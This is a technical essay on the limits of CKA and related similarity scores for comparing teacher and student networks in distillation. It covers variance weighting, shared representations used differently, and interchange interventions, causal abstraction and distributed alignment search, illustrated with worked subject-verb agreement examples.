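Cloos and colleagues optimized CKA and angular Procrustes similarity together to map which combinations of scores were possible for one set of recordings. A high Procrustes score always came with a high CKA score, but a high CKA score could come with a much lower Procrustes score. *Contravariance Theory* appears to contradict the second finding by arguing that high linear CKA implies high similarity under a scaled form of Procrustes.

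The disagreement is largely about what counts as high. A CKA of exactly 1 means that the two Gram matrices are proportional, so the student can't be missing a component. A CKA close enough to 1 must therefore come with a high Procrustes score too, but it may have to be very close. For example, if a teacher has one component of variance 10 and a hundred components of variance 0.1 each, a student that keeps only the first loses half of the total variance. Its NBS is 0.707, but its CKA is 0.995.

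### Dominant neurons in language models

*Latent-MOPD* (October 2026) shows how much a few neurons can change the CKA score in current language models. Fang, Hong and colleagues developed a method for distilling several specialist teachers into one student, and used CKA to help choose which layers to align. They compared a 1.5-billion-parameter student with three 7-billion-parameter teachers, layer by layer, on 24,568 token positions. CKA was lowest at layer 13 of 28, between 0.116 and 0.124.

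They then set the 1% of neurons with the largest average absolute activation to zero in each network and recomputed the score. This removed 15 neurons from each layer of the student and 36 from each layer of the teachers. The lowest score rose to between 0.430 and 0.451. Three other teachers, which had the same size and origin as the student, were least similar to it at the last layer, with scores of 0.886 to 0.930. After the neurons were set to zero, these rose to between 0.948 and 0.976, and the least similar layer was now between layers 18 and 22.

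The dominant neurons here hid a similarity between the networks, whereas the dominant component in the worked example hid a difference. The middle layers of the student and the larger teachers were still the least alike after masking, so a few neurons did not fully explain the low scores there.

Fang and colleagues took these measurements before they began their own training. The student had already been distilled, but not from these teachers, so the scores compare related networks rather than a finished teacher and student pair. They also masked the neurons only when calculating CKA. They did not run the networks without those neurons, which would have shown whether the outputs depended on them.

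### Small variance can have a large effect

CKA gives little weight to features with little variance, but these features can still strongly affect the output because a later layer can multiply a small signal by a large weight. Suppose the output is $w_1z_1 + w_2z_2$, where $z_1$ is the topic component with variance 9 and $z_2$ is the subject's number with variance 1. Each component contributes $w_i^2\lambda_i$ to the variance of the output, where $\lambda_i$ is the component's own variance. If $w_2$ is three times $w_1$, the two components contribute equally, even though the topic counts 81 times as much in CKA.

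Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, show that trained networks can develop this kind of imbalance without anyone designing it. They trained small networks to compute two features from lists of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks computed both perfectly on new inputs and read both from the same layer, but the easy feature accounted for far more of that layer's variance. In one such network, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*).

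If each feature occupies one component and many tiny components share the remaining variance, applying the rule for a missing component to these shares gives a CKA of about 0.995 for a student that lost the hard feature entirely. That student would get about half of the hard questions wrong.

In the 2024 paper, Lampinen and his co-authors tested whether the weak signal causally affects the network's answers. They calculated the average difference between activations with the hard feature present and activations with it absent, then added multiples of this difference to the network's activations or subtracted them. This could flip the hard answer on every test input, and only extremely large changes also affected the easy answer. The same procedure worked for the easy feature, but it took a larger change because inputs with and without the feature lie farther apart along the easy direction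 than along the hard one.

When Lampinen and his co-authors removed all but the top two principal components, the network still always got the easy answer right, but its hard answers were no better than guessing. The hard answers improved only when they kept at least four components.

The 2025 paper also uses representational similarity analysis to compare whole networks. A network that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on only the hard feature did not look especially similar to one another. This is close to the case of a student that lacks a feature, but the comparison did not use CKA. Cloos and colleagues found that a high score on common versions of representational similarity analysis does not guarantee a high CKA score, or the reverse, so the exact pattern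 might differ under CKA.

Grammatical number seems to be one of the features that account for little variance. In the 2024 paper, Lampinen and his co-authors trained transformers to answer questions about English sentences generated from a grammar. Near the output, the identity of a noun accounted for much more variance than whether it was singular or plural. They suggest this is because a noun's identity has many possible values and its number has only two.

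The imbalance is common but not universal. Teaching a network the hard feature first narrowed the gap, and one combination of training settings slightly reversed it. In some image classifiers, shape accounted for more of the variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. The causal test shows that a feature's small share of the variance is not evidence that its causal role is small. The test covered only one kind of small network, so it does not show how often low-variance features matter in large language models.

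### Restricting the comparison to the feature

To keep other variation from masking the feature, we could find the direction that encodes the subject's number in each network, project the activations onto it, and compute CKA on the projections. Each representation then has a single column, so CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the two columns. In the worked example, the student with noise in place of the subject's number scores 0 instead of 0.988. The student with topic alone has no direction that encodes the subject's number, which shows that it lacks the feature.

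How well this works depends on the inputs used to find the direction. On ordinary text, a search for the subject's number in the nearest-noun student would find the nearest noun's number, because the two almost always agree. Their correlation is 0.9, so the restricted score would be 0.81. Using only sentences with attractors, where the nearest noun always has the opposite number from the subject, would be worse, because the correlation would be $-1$ and squaring it would give a perfect score. The probe set needs equal numbers of all four combinations of singular and plural for the subject and nearest noun, so that the two features are uncorrelated. It should also be separate from the inputs used to find the direction, to avoid the overfitting that makes CCA useless for wide layers.

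Another version of the repair restricts the inputs instead of the activations. We could compare pairs such as "the key to the cabinets" and "the keys to the cabinets", which differ only in the subject's number. A single pair is useless because centring turns its two activations into a vector and its negative, so CKA is exactly 1 for any two networks that respond to the difference at all. With many pairs, we can subtract each pair's average from both of its members, which removes what they share, including the topic. The score is then high if changing the subject from singular to plural has a consistent effect on the activations in both networks. A student that encodes only the nearest noun shows no change.

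These restricted scores solve the problem of variance weighting, but CKA ignores overall scale. A student that encodes the subject's number weakly can therefore score as high as one that encodes it strongly, so it makes sense to also report how much of each network's variance the feature explains.

Both versions also require the researcher to know the feature in advance. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) warn that the usual methods of finding candidate features, such as examining the top principal components, are biased towards high-variance ones. An auditor who has never thought of the subject's number would not know to restrict the comparison to it, and the ordinary score of 0.994 would give no reason to look further.

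Even a perfect restricted score does not show that the student uses the feature. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) stresses that CKA and Procrustes distance concern what a linear readout could extract, and were never intended to show that two systems have the same mechanism. Lampinen and colleagues count a pattern of activity as a representation of something only if an observer can reliably decode the information from it and intervening on it changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. Restricted similarity is evidence only for the first condition, so a nearest-noun student that carries the subject's number without using it could still get a perfect score.

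## Can two networks share a representation and use it differently?

Any layer divides a network into a first part that turns an input into activations and a second part that turns those activations into an output. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, call these the representation map $R$ and the task map $T$, so the whole network computes $T(R(x))$. CKA compares the teacher's $R_t(x)$ with the student's $R_s(x)$ over the probe set. It does not use the task maps $T_t$ and $T_s$, so replacing either with any other function would not change the score at that layer.

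Similarity scores computed only from one layer's activations, including Procrustes distance, CCA and the restricted versions of CKA, cannot establish whether two networks use a feature in the same way. The effect of changing a feature inside a layer depends on what the later layers do with the change, which these scores do not measure, however accurately we estimate them.

*POUR* (2025), a paper on removing learned information from networks, lists CKA's invariance to rotation as one of the score's advantages. But Csiszárik and colleagues point out that feeding a rotated copy of a layer's activations into the network's own later layers typically changes performance a great deal, even though the copy's CKA with the original is 1.

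Trained networks provide less artificial examples. Csiszárik and colleagues cite a study of continual learning in which a network learned several tasks one after another, and CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped drastically. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compared a normally trained image classifier with one that had memorized random labels and an untrained one. The early layers of the normal classifier had fairly high CKA scores with those of the other two, although the three networks' image filters looked very different and were not equally useful for classification. The later layers of the network that memorized random labels must also use their input quite differently from those of the normal classifier.

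### One layer, two readers

The two rules for subject-verb agreement give a simple example of the problem. Suppose a layer of the teacher has two neurons. One has activation $z$, which is $1$ if the subject is plural and $-1$ if it is singular. The other has activation $c$, which encodes the grammatical number of the nearest noun in the same way. The student has an identical layer. Singular and plural are equally common for both nouns, and $z$ and $c$ are equal on 95% of inputs. The teacher's later layers use $z$ to choose the verb form, while the student's use $c$.

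CKA at this layer is 1, because the two representations are the same table of numbers. It would still be 1 if the student stored $(z+c)/\sqrt{2}$ in one neuron and $(z-c)/\sqrt{2}$ in the other, because this is a rotation and rotations don't change CKA.

The outputs are less alike. The teacher outputs $z$ and the student outputs $c$. The correlation between them is 0.90, so CKA on the outputs is 0.81.

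If we flip the sign of $z$ inside the layer on every input and leave $c$ alone, the teacher's verb changes every time and the student's never does. Flipping only $c$ does the reverse. The two networks have the same representation of the subject's number but differ almost completely in how they use it.

### Comparing every layer

However, researchers usually compare more than one layer, and in this example the output layer reveals a difference. A defender of similarity scores could argue that the comparison should have continued past the shared layer or included more sentences with attractors.

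How well this works depends on the probe set. Suppose the next layer in each network keeps $z$ and $c$ and adds a third neuron with the network's answer. This resembles a transformer, where each layer adds its result to the existing activations instead of replacing them. The table shows the scores for different shares of inputs on which $z$ and $c$ agree, which are also the shares on which the two networks choose the same verb.

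| Inputs on which $z$ and $c$ agree | CKA, shared layer | CKA, next layer | CKA, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.977 | 0.81 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Flipping $z$ has the same effect in every row. It changes all of the teacher's verbs and none of the student's.

When $z$ and $c$ agree on half the inputs, comparing all the layers shows that the networks diverge somewhere between the shared layer, where the score is perfect, and the output, where it is zero. Comparing the verbs the networks choose on the same sentences would already have shown that they follow different rules. The layer scores only help to find where the difference arises.

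On ordinary text, with agreement on 95% of inputs, the CKA score at the next layer falls only to 0.977. A real layer also encodes many other properties of the sentence, and these would hide most of that drop because CKA weights components by their variance. For example, if both networks also had a topic neuron with variance 9, the score would be 0.998, and the difference from a perfect score would be easy to miss.

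If $z$ and $c$ agree on every probe input, comparing layers cannot distinguish the networks. All the activations in this example then depend on a single value, singular or plural, so every centred Gram matrix is a multiple of the same matrix. Every teacher layer scores 1 with every student layer, and the outputs are identical. Only the intervention distinguishes the networks, because it creates a combination of $z$ and $c$ that no probe sentence produces. This combination also occurs naturally, in sentences with an attractor.

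In the last row, every sentence contains an attractor and the networks choose opposite verbs every time. CKA is still 1 at every layer because squaring the correlation removes its sign.

Distillation makes some of these cases more likely than others. A student that reads $c$ on ordinary text disagrees with the teacher on 5% of sentences, so its distillation loss is above zero. Its layer already contains $z$, so changing a few weights in the next layer would remove the loss, and training should push it toward that change. Distillation doesn't always succeed even when the student has enough capacity, but a student is most likely to keep reading the wrong feature when the two features agree throughout the training data. A probe set drawn from the same data will then also lack sentences where the features disagree.

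Sometimes no choice of inputs can reveal a difference between two networks. Suppose that both networks store the subject's number twice, in neurons $z_1$ and $z_2$, which are equal for every possible sentence. The teacher uses $z_1$ to choose its verb, and the student uses $z_2$. The two networks then have the same outputs and scores on every input, but flipping $z_1$ alone changes only the teacher's verb. This is a difference in causal organization more than in causal use, because flipping both copies changes the verb in both networks. It would still matter to an engineer who edits $z_1$ in the student and expects the edit to work as it did in the teacher.

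### All the ways to compute the same function

The example has two neurons and hand-picked weights. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out how much freedom there is in choosing the weights for a whole class of networks, two-layer linear networks. These multiply the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$ to get the hidden activations $h = W_1x$, then multiply $h$ by $W_2$ to get the output. They can only compute linear functions, but they do have a hidden layer, and they are simple enough that we can describe exactly every set of weights that fits the training data as well as possible.

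The source of the freedom is easy to see. For any invertible matrix $Q$ of the right size, we can replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. The output stays the same because

$$W_2Q^{-1}\,QW_1 = W_2W_1$$

but the hidden activations change from $h$ to $Qh$. There is more freedom if some variation in the inputs is irrelevant to the task. The hidden layer can carry this variation in almost any form, provided $W_2$ cancels or ignores it.

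Braun and colleagues distinguish four types of solution by what the weights minimize in addition to the training error. In the table, $X$ is the matrix of training inputs.

| Solution | Also minimizes | Gram matrix of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Fixed by the training data |
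| Minimum weight-norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Fixed by the training data |

To illustrate "almost arbitrary", they found optimal weights for a task about the positions of items in a hierarchy that make the items' hidden representations form the outline of an elephant. For the two minimum-norm types, the hidden activations can still rotate, but their Gram matrix is fixed. It reflects the structure of the task, though it generally differs between the two types.

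Two networks can have the same hidden layer but different outputs if they differ only in $W_2$. In the agreement example, the teacher and student have the same $W_1$, but $W_2$ is $(1, 0)$ in the teacher and $(0, 1)$ in the student. Networks with different hidden layers can also produce the same output if $W_2$ compensates for the difference.

Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among their solutions and compared their representations along the way. They used representational similarity analysis and linear regression instead of CKA, but the argument also applies to CKA because CKA depends on the same Gram matrices after centring. When a least-squares solution was involved, the similarity scores fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks that computed the same function. How well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on the types of solution, and much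 less on whether the networks computed the same function.

Minimum-norm solutions gave stable scores, but even two of these solutions can have the same geometry and compute different functions. The formulas for their Gram matrices do not include the directions of the network's outputs. If we train a second network on rotated versions of the same targets, its hidden layer has the same Gram matrix but its outputs differ. In the simplest case, one network gives "is" wherever the other gives "are".

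### Why noise in the weights removes the freedom

Trained networks often have hidden layers that reflect their task, so something must usually limit this freedom. Braun and colleagues tested three possible causes.

Good performance on new data does not determine a network's hidden layer. The error on new inputs depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, and many different hidden layers give the same product. Robustness to input noise does not determine the hidden layer either. Input noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$ to the expected loss, and this term also depends only on the product. It favours least-squares solutions, whose hidden layers are almost arbitrary.

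Noise in the weights is different. With suitable scaling of the noise, the expected loss increases with

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$$

which is exactly what the minimum representation-norm solution minimizes. Small random changes to $W_2$ multiply every hidden activation, including those that the network doesn't use, so unused activations add error to the output. A network could reduce this error by shrinking all its activations, but it would then need larger weights in $W_2$ to get the same output, and these amplify any noise in $W_1$.

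In the agreement example, the teacher's weight on $c$ is zero. If we add noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to both weights in $W_2$, the mean squared error from this noise is $2\sigma^2$, half of it from $c$, which now affects the output. A teacher that dropped $c$ from the layer would have an error of only $\sigma^2$. Pressure to reduce this error would lead the teacher to keep only $z$ and the student to keep only $c$, and CKA between their hidden layers would fall from 1 to 0.81. CKA would then give some information about use, because each hidden layer would contain only what its network uses.

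Training methods that favour small weights push in this direction, and Braun and colleagues suggest that such pressures may explain why separate networks often develop similar representations. Their analysis covers all the optimal solutions but doesn't predict which one training will find. A language model also has to predict many things. Whether the nearest noun is singular or plural may not help it choose the verb but may help it predict a later pronoun, so there may be no pressure to drop that information from the layer.

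Braun and colleagues checked whether the same freedom exists in nonlinear networks. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activations on 1,024 training images so that together they formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before. They also changed networks without changing their output at all, for example by adding neurons with no outgoing weights, or by duplicating neurons and halving their outgoing weights. The altered networks were just as accurate on test images, but they generally lost accuracy faster when the weights became noisy, as the theory for linear networks suggests.

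### Neurons that share the work differently

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they use CKA to judge whether a model works like a brain. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues argue that the score gives little information about how functions are distributed across a population of neurons. CKA treats each stimulus as a point whose coordinates are the responses of all the neurons. The researchers instead treat each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its responses to all the stimuli. Neurons in the mouse retina then fall into separate clusters that match known cell types, while those in the primary visual cortex form a continuum.

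Researchers trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits, some with an extra loss that pulled neurons with the same preferred digit towards the same response pattern. All the networks were about 98.5% accurate. Neurons in the ordinary networks responded to several digits to varying degrees, while many neurons in the networks trained with the extra loss specialized in a single digit. Mean CKA similarity to the ordinary networks was 0.976 both with and without the extra loss. A score based on the arrangement of the neurons fell from 0.958 without the extra loss to 0.502 with it.

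The two groups also differed in ways that CKA did not reflect. In the networks with specialists, neurons that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected, and different digits relied on more separate sets of neurons. On heavily blurred images, these networks were 28.2% accurate, compared with 31.8% for the ordinary ones.

The brain recordings covered the mouse retina and several areas of the visual cortex. A well-chosen 5% of the neurons brought CKA with the full population close to its maximum, and even random subsets scored well on CKA. Choosing neurons from across the population or from a few tight clusters usually made little difference. However, it sometimes affected the accuracy of a classifier that labels each stimulus by its nearest neighbours, which fell from 0.80 to 0.20 in one set of visual cortex recordings. If many different subsets reproduce the geometry, a high similarity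 score doesn't establish which neurons the next brain area reads, or whether a student reads $z$ or $c$.

This evidence is less direct than an intervention, because Bertram and colleagues estimated each neuron's contribution from gradients and activations without setting any feature to a new value. They do not claim that their method identifies causal circuits. Some of the difference they created may also be a rotation of the representation, which CKA is designed to ignore. A rotation can turn specialist neurons into neurons with mixed responses, but the network computes the same thing if the next layer's weights are rotated to match. The two groups did behave differently on blurred images, but the difference was small.

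### Low scores for the same function

A low score can be just as misleading. Csiszárik and colleagues took a trained image classifier and inserted an extra linear layer in the middle, which at first passed the activations on unchanged. They trained only this layer, to keep the classifier accurate while lowering the CKA between the altered activations and the originals. CKA fell below 0.7 while accuracy stayed essentially the same. When they used such layers to connect separately trained networks of the same general type, CKA averaged 0.922. So a network can score lower with a slightly altered copy of itself than with a different network.

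A single input can have an even larger effect. Davari and colleagues calculated what happens to linear CKA when two representations are identical except that one input lies far from its original position in one of them. As the distance grows, the score approaches

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert \hat x\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}, \qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

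Here $\hat x$ is the input's original position, with all positions measured from the average, and $D$ is an estimate of how many dimensions the representation effectively fills. With 1,000 inputs, a $D$ of 25 and an $\hat x$ of typical length, the limit is 0.005. The other 999 inputs are in the same places in both representations, but the outlier accounts for almost all the variance in one of them.

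The move doesn't affect the output if it is in a direction to which the next layer gives zero weight. All later activations then stay the same, and so does the effect of changing any feature the network uses. Conversely, if both networks place the same input extremely far from the rest, both Gram matrices depend almost entirely on that input, and the score approaches 1 however the networks represent the others. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced high similarity among the later layers of large image classifiers to a few dominant inputs of this kind.

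In a test on a real image classifier, moving a single input made CKA low only when the input moved a long way. Moving a whole class of images lowered CKA at much shorter distances. The class was moved in a direction that kept the classes apart, so one linear classifier was over 90% accurate on both the original and the altered activations, but CKA still dropped quickly to about 0.

Davari and colleagues also trained networks to have whatever pattern of CKA scores they wanted between layers, including patterns shaped like a Christmas tree and a sword. They started with a classifier that was 85.9% accurate and retrained it with two losses. A distillation loss kept its outputs close to the original's, and a second loss pushed the CKA scores towards a target. The retrained network was 85.5% accurate when all its layers were made to look alike, and 85.4% accurate when they were made to look as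 different as possible.

These networks are students of the original classifier, since they learned to imitate its outputs. But the scores compare layers within the student, so the experiment doesn't show how much CKA between teacher and student could change. Accuracy is also a weak test of whether the retrained network works in the same way, and some of its features may have changed roles. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit linear CKA, and that many applications may never encounter the transformations they studied. They advise particular caution when researchers don't know how a model was trained.

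Activity unrelated to the task can lower the CKA score even when no one is trying to lower it. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, compare a representation that fills $k$ dimensions with a copy that also has many noisy neurons. When the noise is strong and spread over very many neurons, CKA is at most on the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $P$ is the number of inputs. Milder noise can also make CKA low. If the student in the agreement example had 98 extra neurons, each with the same variance as $z$ but unrelated to either noun, its CKA with the teacher's layer would be 0.19 on ordinary text.

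Qian and Pehlevan recommend linear regression in such cases, with the student's activations used to predict the teacher's. This prediction is perfect because the regression can ignore the student's extra neurons, whereas the teacher's activations predict very little of the student's. Regressing in this direction corrects a misleadingly low score, but it does not detect differences in how later layers use the representation, because in the original example each network's layer predicts the other's perfectly in both directions.

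### When a hard task forces a match

None of these constructions shows how often training produces networks that share a representation and use it differently. Some evidence suggests that ordinary training produces less variety than is mathematically possible. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 small recurrent networks, from different random starting points, to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected. All 40 found essentially the same solution, which stores the running total as a stable state of the network. To get a different mechanism, they had to penalize new networks when their activity could predict that of an earlier network. The new networks solved the task with oscillating activity.

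In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi give conditions under which such agreement is inevitable. They define two kinds of match between layers of two networks. In a weak match, a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activations into the other's on every input in the task. In a strong match, individual neurons correspond one to one, apart from their scale. They measure both before the layer applies its nonlinear function.

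They prove that if two adjacent layers match weakly, the neurons that the task needs in the earlier layer must match strongly. The reason is easiest to see with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Each neuron's contribution to the next layer has a bend where its input crosses zero. A linear map cannot remove a bend or create a new one, so if the next layers match too, the bends must occur at the same places in both networks. The share of neurons that must match is at least $m/d$, where $d$ is the number of neurons in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number of useful neurons with which any network of that design could solve the task. If the task needs 80 of 100 neurons, at least 80% must match.

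According to another theorem, if two networks match weakly at the output layer and neither has redundant neurons, then they match strongly at every earlier layer. Exceptions require special combinations of weights that have probability zero when the weights are drawn from any smooth distribution.

The theorem's assumptions rule out the agreement example, so the two do not conflict. The teacher's $c$ neuron has no effect on the next layer, so a teacher without redundant neurons would not have it, and the student would not have $z$. If the task includes sentences with attractors, the outputs don't match weakly either. Networks that meet the assumptions use the features they carry, much as the linear networks that have to withstand noisy weights do.

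Real teachers and students may not meet these conditions. GPT-2, for example, seems to have a backup for the attention head that continues number sequences, which is a form of redundancy. Yamins and Nayebi say it remains to be tested whether real networks are minimal in the required sense and whether training avoids the exceptional weights. For transformers, their results on individual neurons and attention heads apply within each layer's components, but not to the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer, where researchers often compute CKA.

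An approximate match at the output may also guarantee little about how closely earlier layers match. The theorem for approximate matches multiplies the squared error by $L^2$ for each layer. If $L$ were 2 in every layer, going back five layers would multiply the squared error by 1,024.

Yamins and Nayebi's proof that raw CKA can approach zero for networks with the same function covers even networks that match weakly. It uses two neurons that are uncorrelated over the inputs. One network has $M$ copies of the first neuron and one of the second, and the other has one copy of the first and $M$ of the second. In each network, the copies share the original neuron's outgoing weight equally, so the next layer receives exactly the same input. The centred Gram matrices are $Mq_1+q_2$ and $q_1+Mq_2$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the contributions of a single copy of each neuron, and the score is

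$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2M}{M^2+1}$$

Ten copies give a score of 0.198, and a hundred give 0.02.

Their remedy is to count each set of duplicate neurons once and put all neurons on the same scale before computing CKA. Under their assumptions, two networks that match weakly then score exactly 1. They add that a score from a finite set of inputs applies only to those inputs, unless the set is rich enough to determine how the networks represent every input in the task.

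## How do interventions show what a feature does inside a network?

An experimenter can change a feature in the teacher and in the student, using only each network's own activations, and then compare the effects on their outputs. Swapping activations between the two networks is a different experiment.

### One swap, step by step

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. To test whether the network makes the verb agree with the subject, we could use "the key to the cabinets" as the base and "the keys to the cabinets" as the source.

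1. Run the network on the source and save the activations that supposedly carry the subject's number.
2. Run the network on the base, which should give "is".
3. During that second run, overwrite the same activations with the saved ones and let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Work out the prediction. If the subject becomes plural and nothing else changes, the verb should be "are".
5. Check whether the network gives that verb.

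Repeating this over many pairs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the output matches the prediction. Geiger and colleagues point out that when the base and source are the same input, this is ordinary accuracy. Such pairs therefore don't test the inside of the network.

The choice of activations and sentences matters a great deal. Take again the teacher and student with an identical layer, where the teacher reads neuron $z$ (the subject's number) and the student reads $c$ (the nearest noun's). The two numbers agree in 95% of ordinary sentences and in half of a balanced set. With randomly paired sentences, the accuracies for "the verb agrees with the subject" are:

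| Neurons swapped | Sentences | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ only | Ordinary | 100% | 50% |
| $z$ only | Balanced | 100% | 50% |
| $z$ and $c$ | Ordinary | 100% | 95% |
| $z$ and $c$ | Balanced | 100% | 50% |

Swapping $z$ has no effect on the student, which still scores 50% because the base's nearest noun matches the source's subject in number half the time. If we keep only the pairs whose subjects differ in number, its accuracy on ordinary text falls to 5%. Swapping the whole layer on ordinary text is a much worse test, because the student then follows the source's nearest noun. That noun almost always has the same number as the source's subject, so the student scores nearly as well as the teacher.

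The effect of swapping activations also depends on the layer. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five language models from the Pythia family on copying a word from earlier in a sequence in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They swapped activations at the position where the model predicts the next word. Swaps in the first three layers never made the output follow the input that the swapped activations came from. Swaps at the best layer did so 92% to 98% of the time in the four larger models. A student with fewer layers will have a different best layer, so the experimenter has to search for the best layer in both networks, and should do so using different input pairs from those used for the final score.

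Even a perfect score doesn't show whether the swapped activations carry the subject's number or the finished verb. Inputs that also differ in tense can distinguish the two. If the base is "today the key to the cabinets" and the source is "yesterday the keys to the cabinets", the model should answer "is" for the base and "were" for the source. If the swapped activations carry only number, the swap should give "are", which differs from both of those answers. If they already contain the finished verb, the swap gives "were".

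### Causal abstraction

The rule "take the subject's number, take the tense, then choose the verb" is a small causal model with two intermediate variables. Causal abstraction is the relation between such a model and a network that implements it. To establish it, Geiger and colleagues first assign a separate group of neurons to each variable and ignore the remaining neurons. They then define which activations count as which value, for example as "singular" or "plural". The small model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that has a counterpart in the small model,

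$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the state of the network after the intervention, and $\tau$ translates that state into values of the variables. On the right, $\omega$ translates the intervention itself, and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the small model after the translated intervention. The equation means that intervening on the network and then translating its state gives the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the small model.

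Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a hand-built network. It takes two pairs of shapes and should output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The small model first checks each pair and then compares the two results. Suppose the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, and the source is square, triangle, triangle, triangle. Each has only one matching pair, so each gives "false". But if we replace the base's result for the first pair with the source's, both results are "mismatch" and the output should be "true". The hand-built network gives the correct output for this swap and every other swap of this kind, including all 531,441 combinations of one base and two sources.

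Two networks share a causal organization exactly when the same small causal model is an abstraction of both. A claim that they share one has to specify the model, because a model with only an input and an output fits any two networks that behave alike.

Real networks rarely fit a causal model perfectly, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. It requires a measure of error, a choice of how often each intervention occurs, and a way to summarize the errors. Interchange intervention accuracy is one version, and the average change in logits is another. A teacher and student that both score 90% can still disagree with each other on 20% of the swaps if they fail on different pairs. It is safer to test both networks on the same pairs and report, along with accuracy, how often their outputs agree and how far each swap moves the logits.

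### Learning which direction to swap

Swapping whole neurons fails when each neuron carries several features. In the rotated version of the same layer, the first neuron holds $(z+c)/\sqrt2$ and the second holds $(z-c)/\sqrt2$, where plural is again $1$ and singular $-1$. The base "the key to the cabinets" has activations $(0, -\sqrt2)$, and the source "the keys to the cabinet" has $(0, \sqrt2)$. Swapping the first neuron therefore changes nothing, while swapping the second changes the number of both nouns.

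Distributed alignment search (DAS) solves this by learning new axes for the layer and swapping along some of them. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a general formula for the swap. When the new axes are a rotation $R$ of the old ones, it becomes

$$\hat h = R^{\top}\left[(I-D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\right]$$

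The matrix $D$ has ones on the diagonal for the axes to swap and zeros everywhere else. The formula rotates both sets of activations, takes the chosen coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back. If we swap only one axis, with direction $u$, it simplifies to

$$\hat h = h_{\text{base}} + u\,u^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

In the example, the direction for the subject's number is $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The swap gives $(\sqrt2, 0)$, the same vector the layer produces for "the keys to the cabinets", so it changes the subject's number and leaves the nearest noun unchanged.

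The experimenter doesn't know $u$ in advance. The small causal model supplies the correct output $c^{(k)}$ for each swap $k$, and training adjusts $R$ to make those outputs likely:

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log p\left(c^{(k)} \mid x^{(k)}, \hat h^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the base input. Training changes only $R$ and leaves the network's weights frozen. The experimenter sets the number of swapped axes, although a variant called Boundless DAS learns this number. The relevant accuracy is measured on new swaps not used in training.

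Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the task with pairs of shapes. Its weights show nothing about how it solves the task, but DAS found a rotation under which the small model was an abstraction of the network. For a teacher and student, the experimenter learns a separate rotation in each. The rotations don't need to resemble each other, and the layers can have different widths, because the experimenter compares the effects of the swaps.

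What DAS finds depends on the sentences it is trained on. In the nearest-noun student, a search on ordinary text would find $c$ and reach 95%. On balanced sentences, no single direction gets this student above about 69% (counting ties as half), compared with 100% for the teacher. The best score is above 50% because intervening along a tilted direction moves some of the difference in $z$ into $c$, which the student uses. The student's own computation never makes this transfer, but DAS selects directions by their effect on the output, so it favors ones that do.

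### Waking a dormant pathway

A leak can be much larger if the network contains a pathway that natural sentences never activate. Suppose the student has a third neuron, $d$, which is 0 on every natural sentence. The student outputs the plural verb when $c + 3d$ is positive and the singular verb when it is negative. On natural sentences, its verb still agrees with the nearest noun.

Now swap along the direction halfway between $z$ and $d$. The swap adds half the difference in $z$ to both neurons, so $d$ becomes

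$$d = \tfrac12\,(z_{\text{source}} - z_{\text{base}})$$

If the source's subject is plural and the base's is singular, $d$ becomes 1 and the student switches to the plural verb. In the opposite case, $d$ becomes $-1$ and it switches to the singular. On every pair where the swap should change the verb, the student behaves as if it used the subject's number, although it does not use that number on any real sentence. Its accuracy over all pairs is 97.5% on ordinary text and 75% on balanced sentences.

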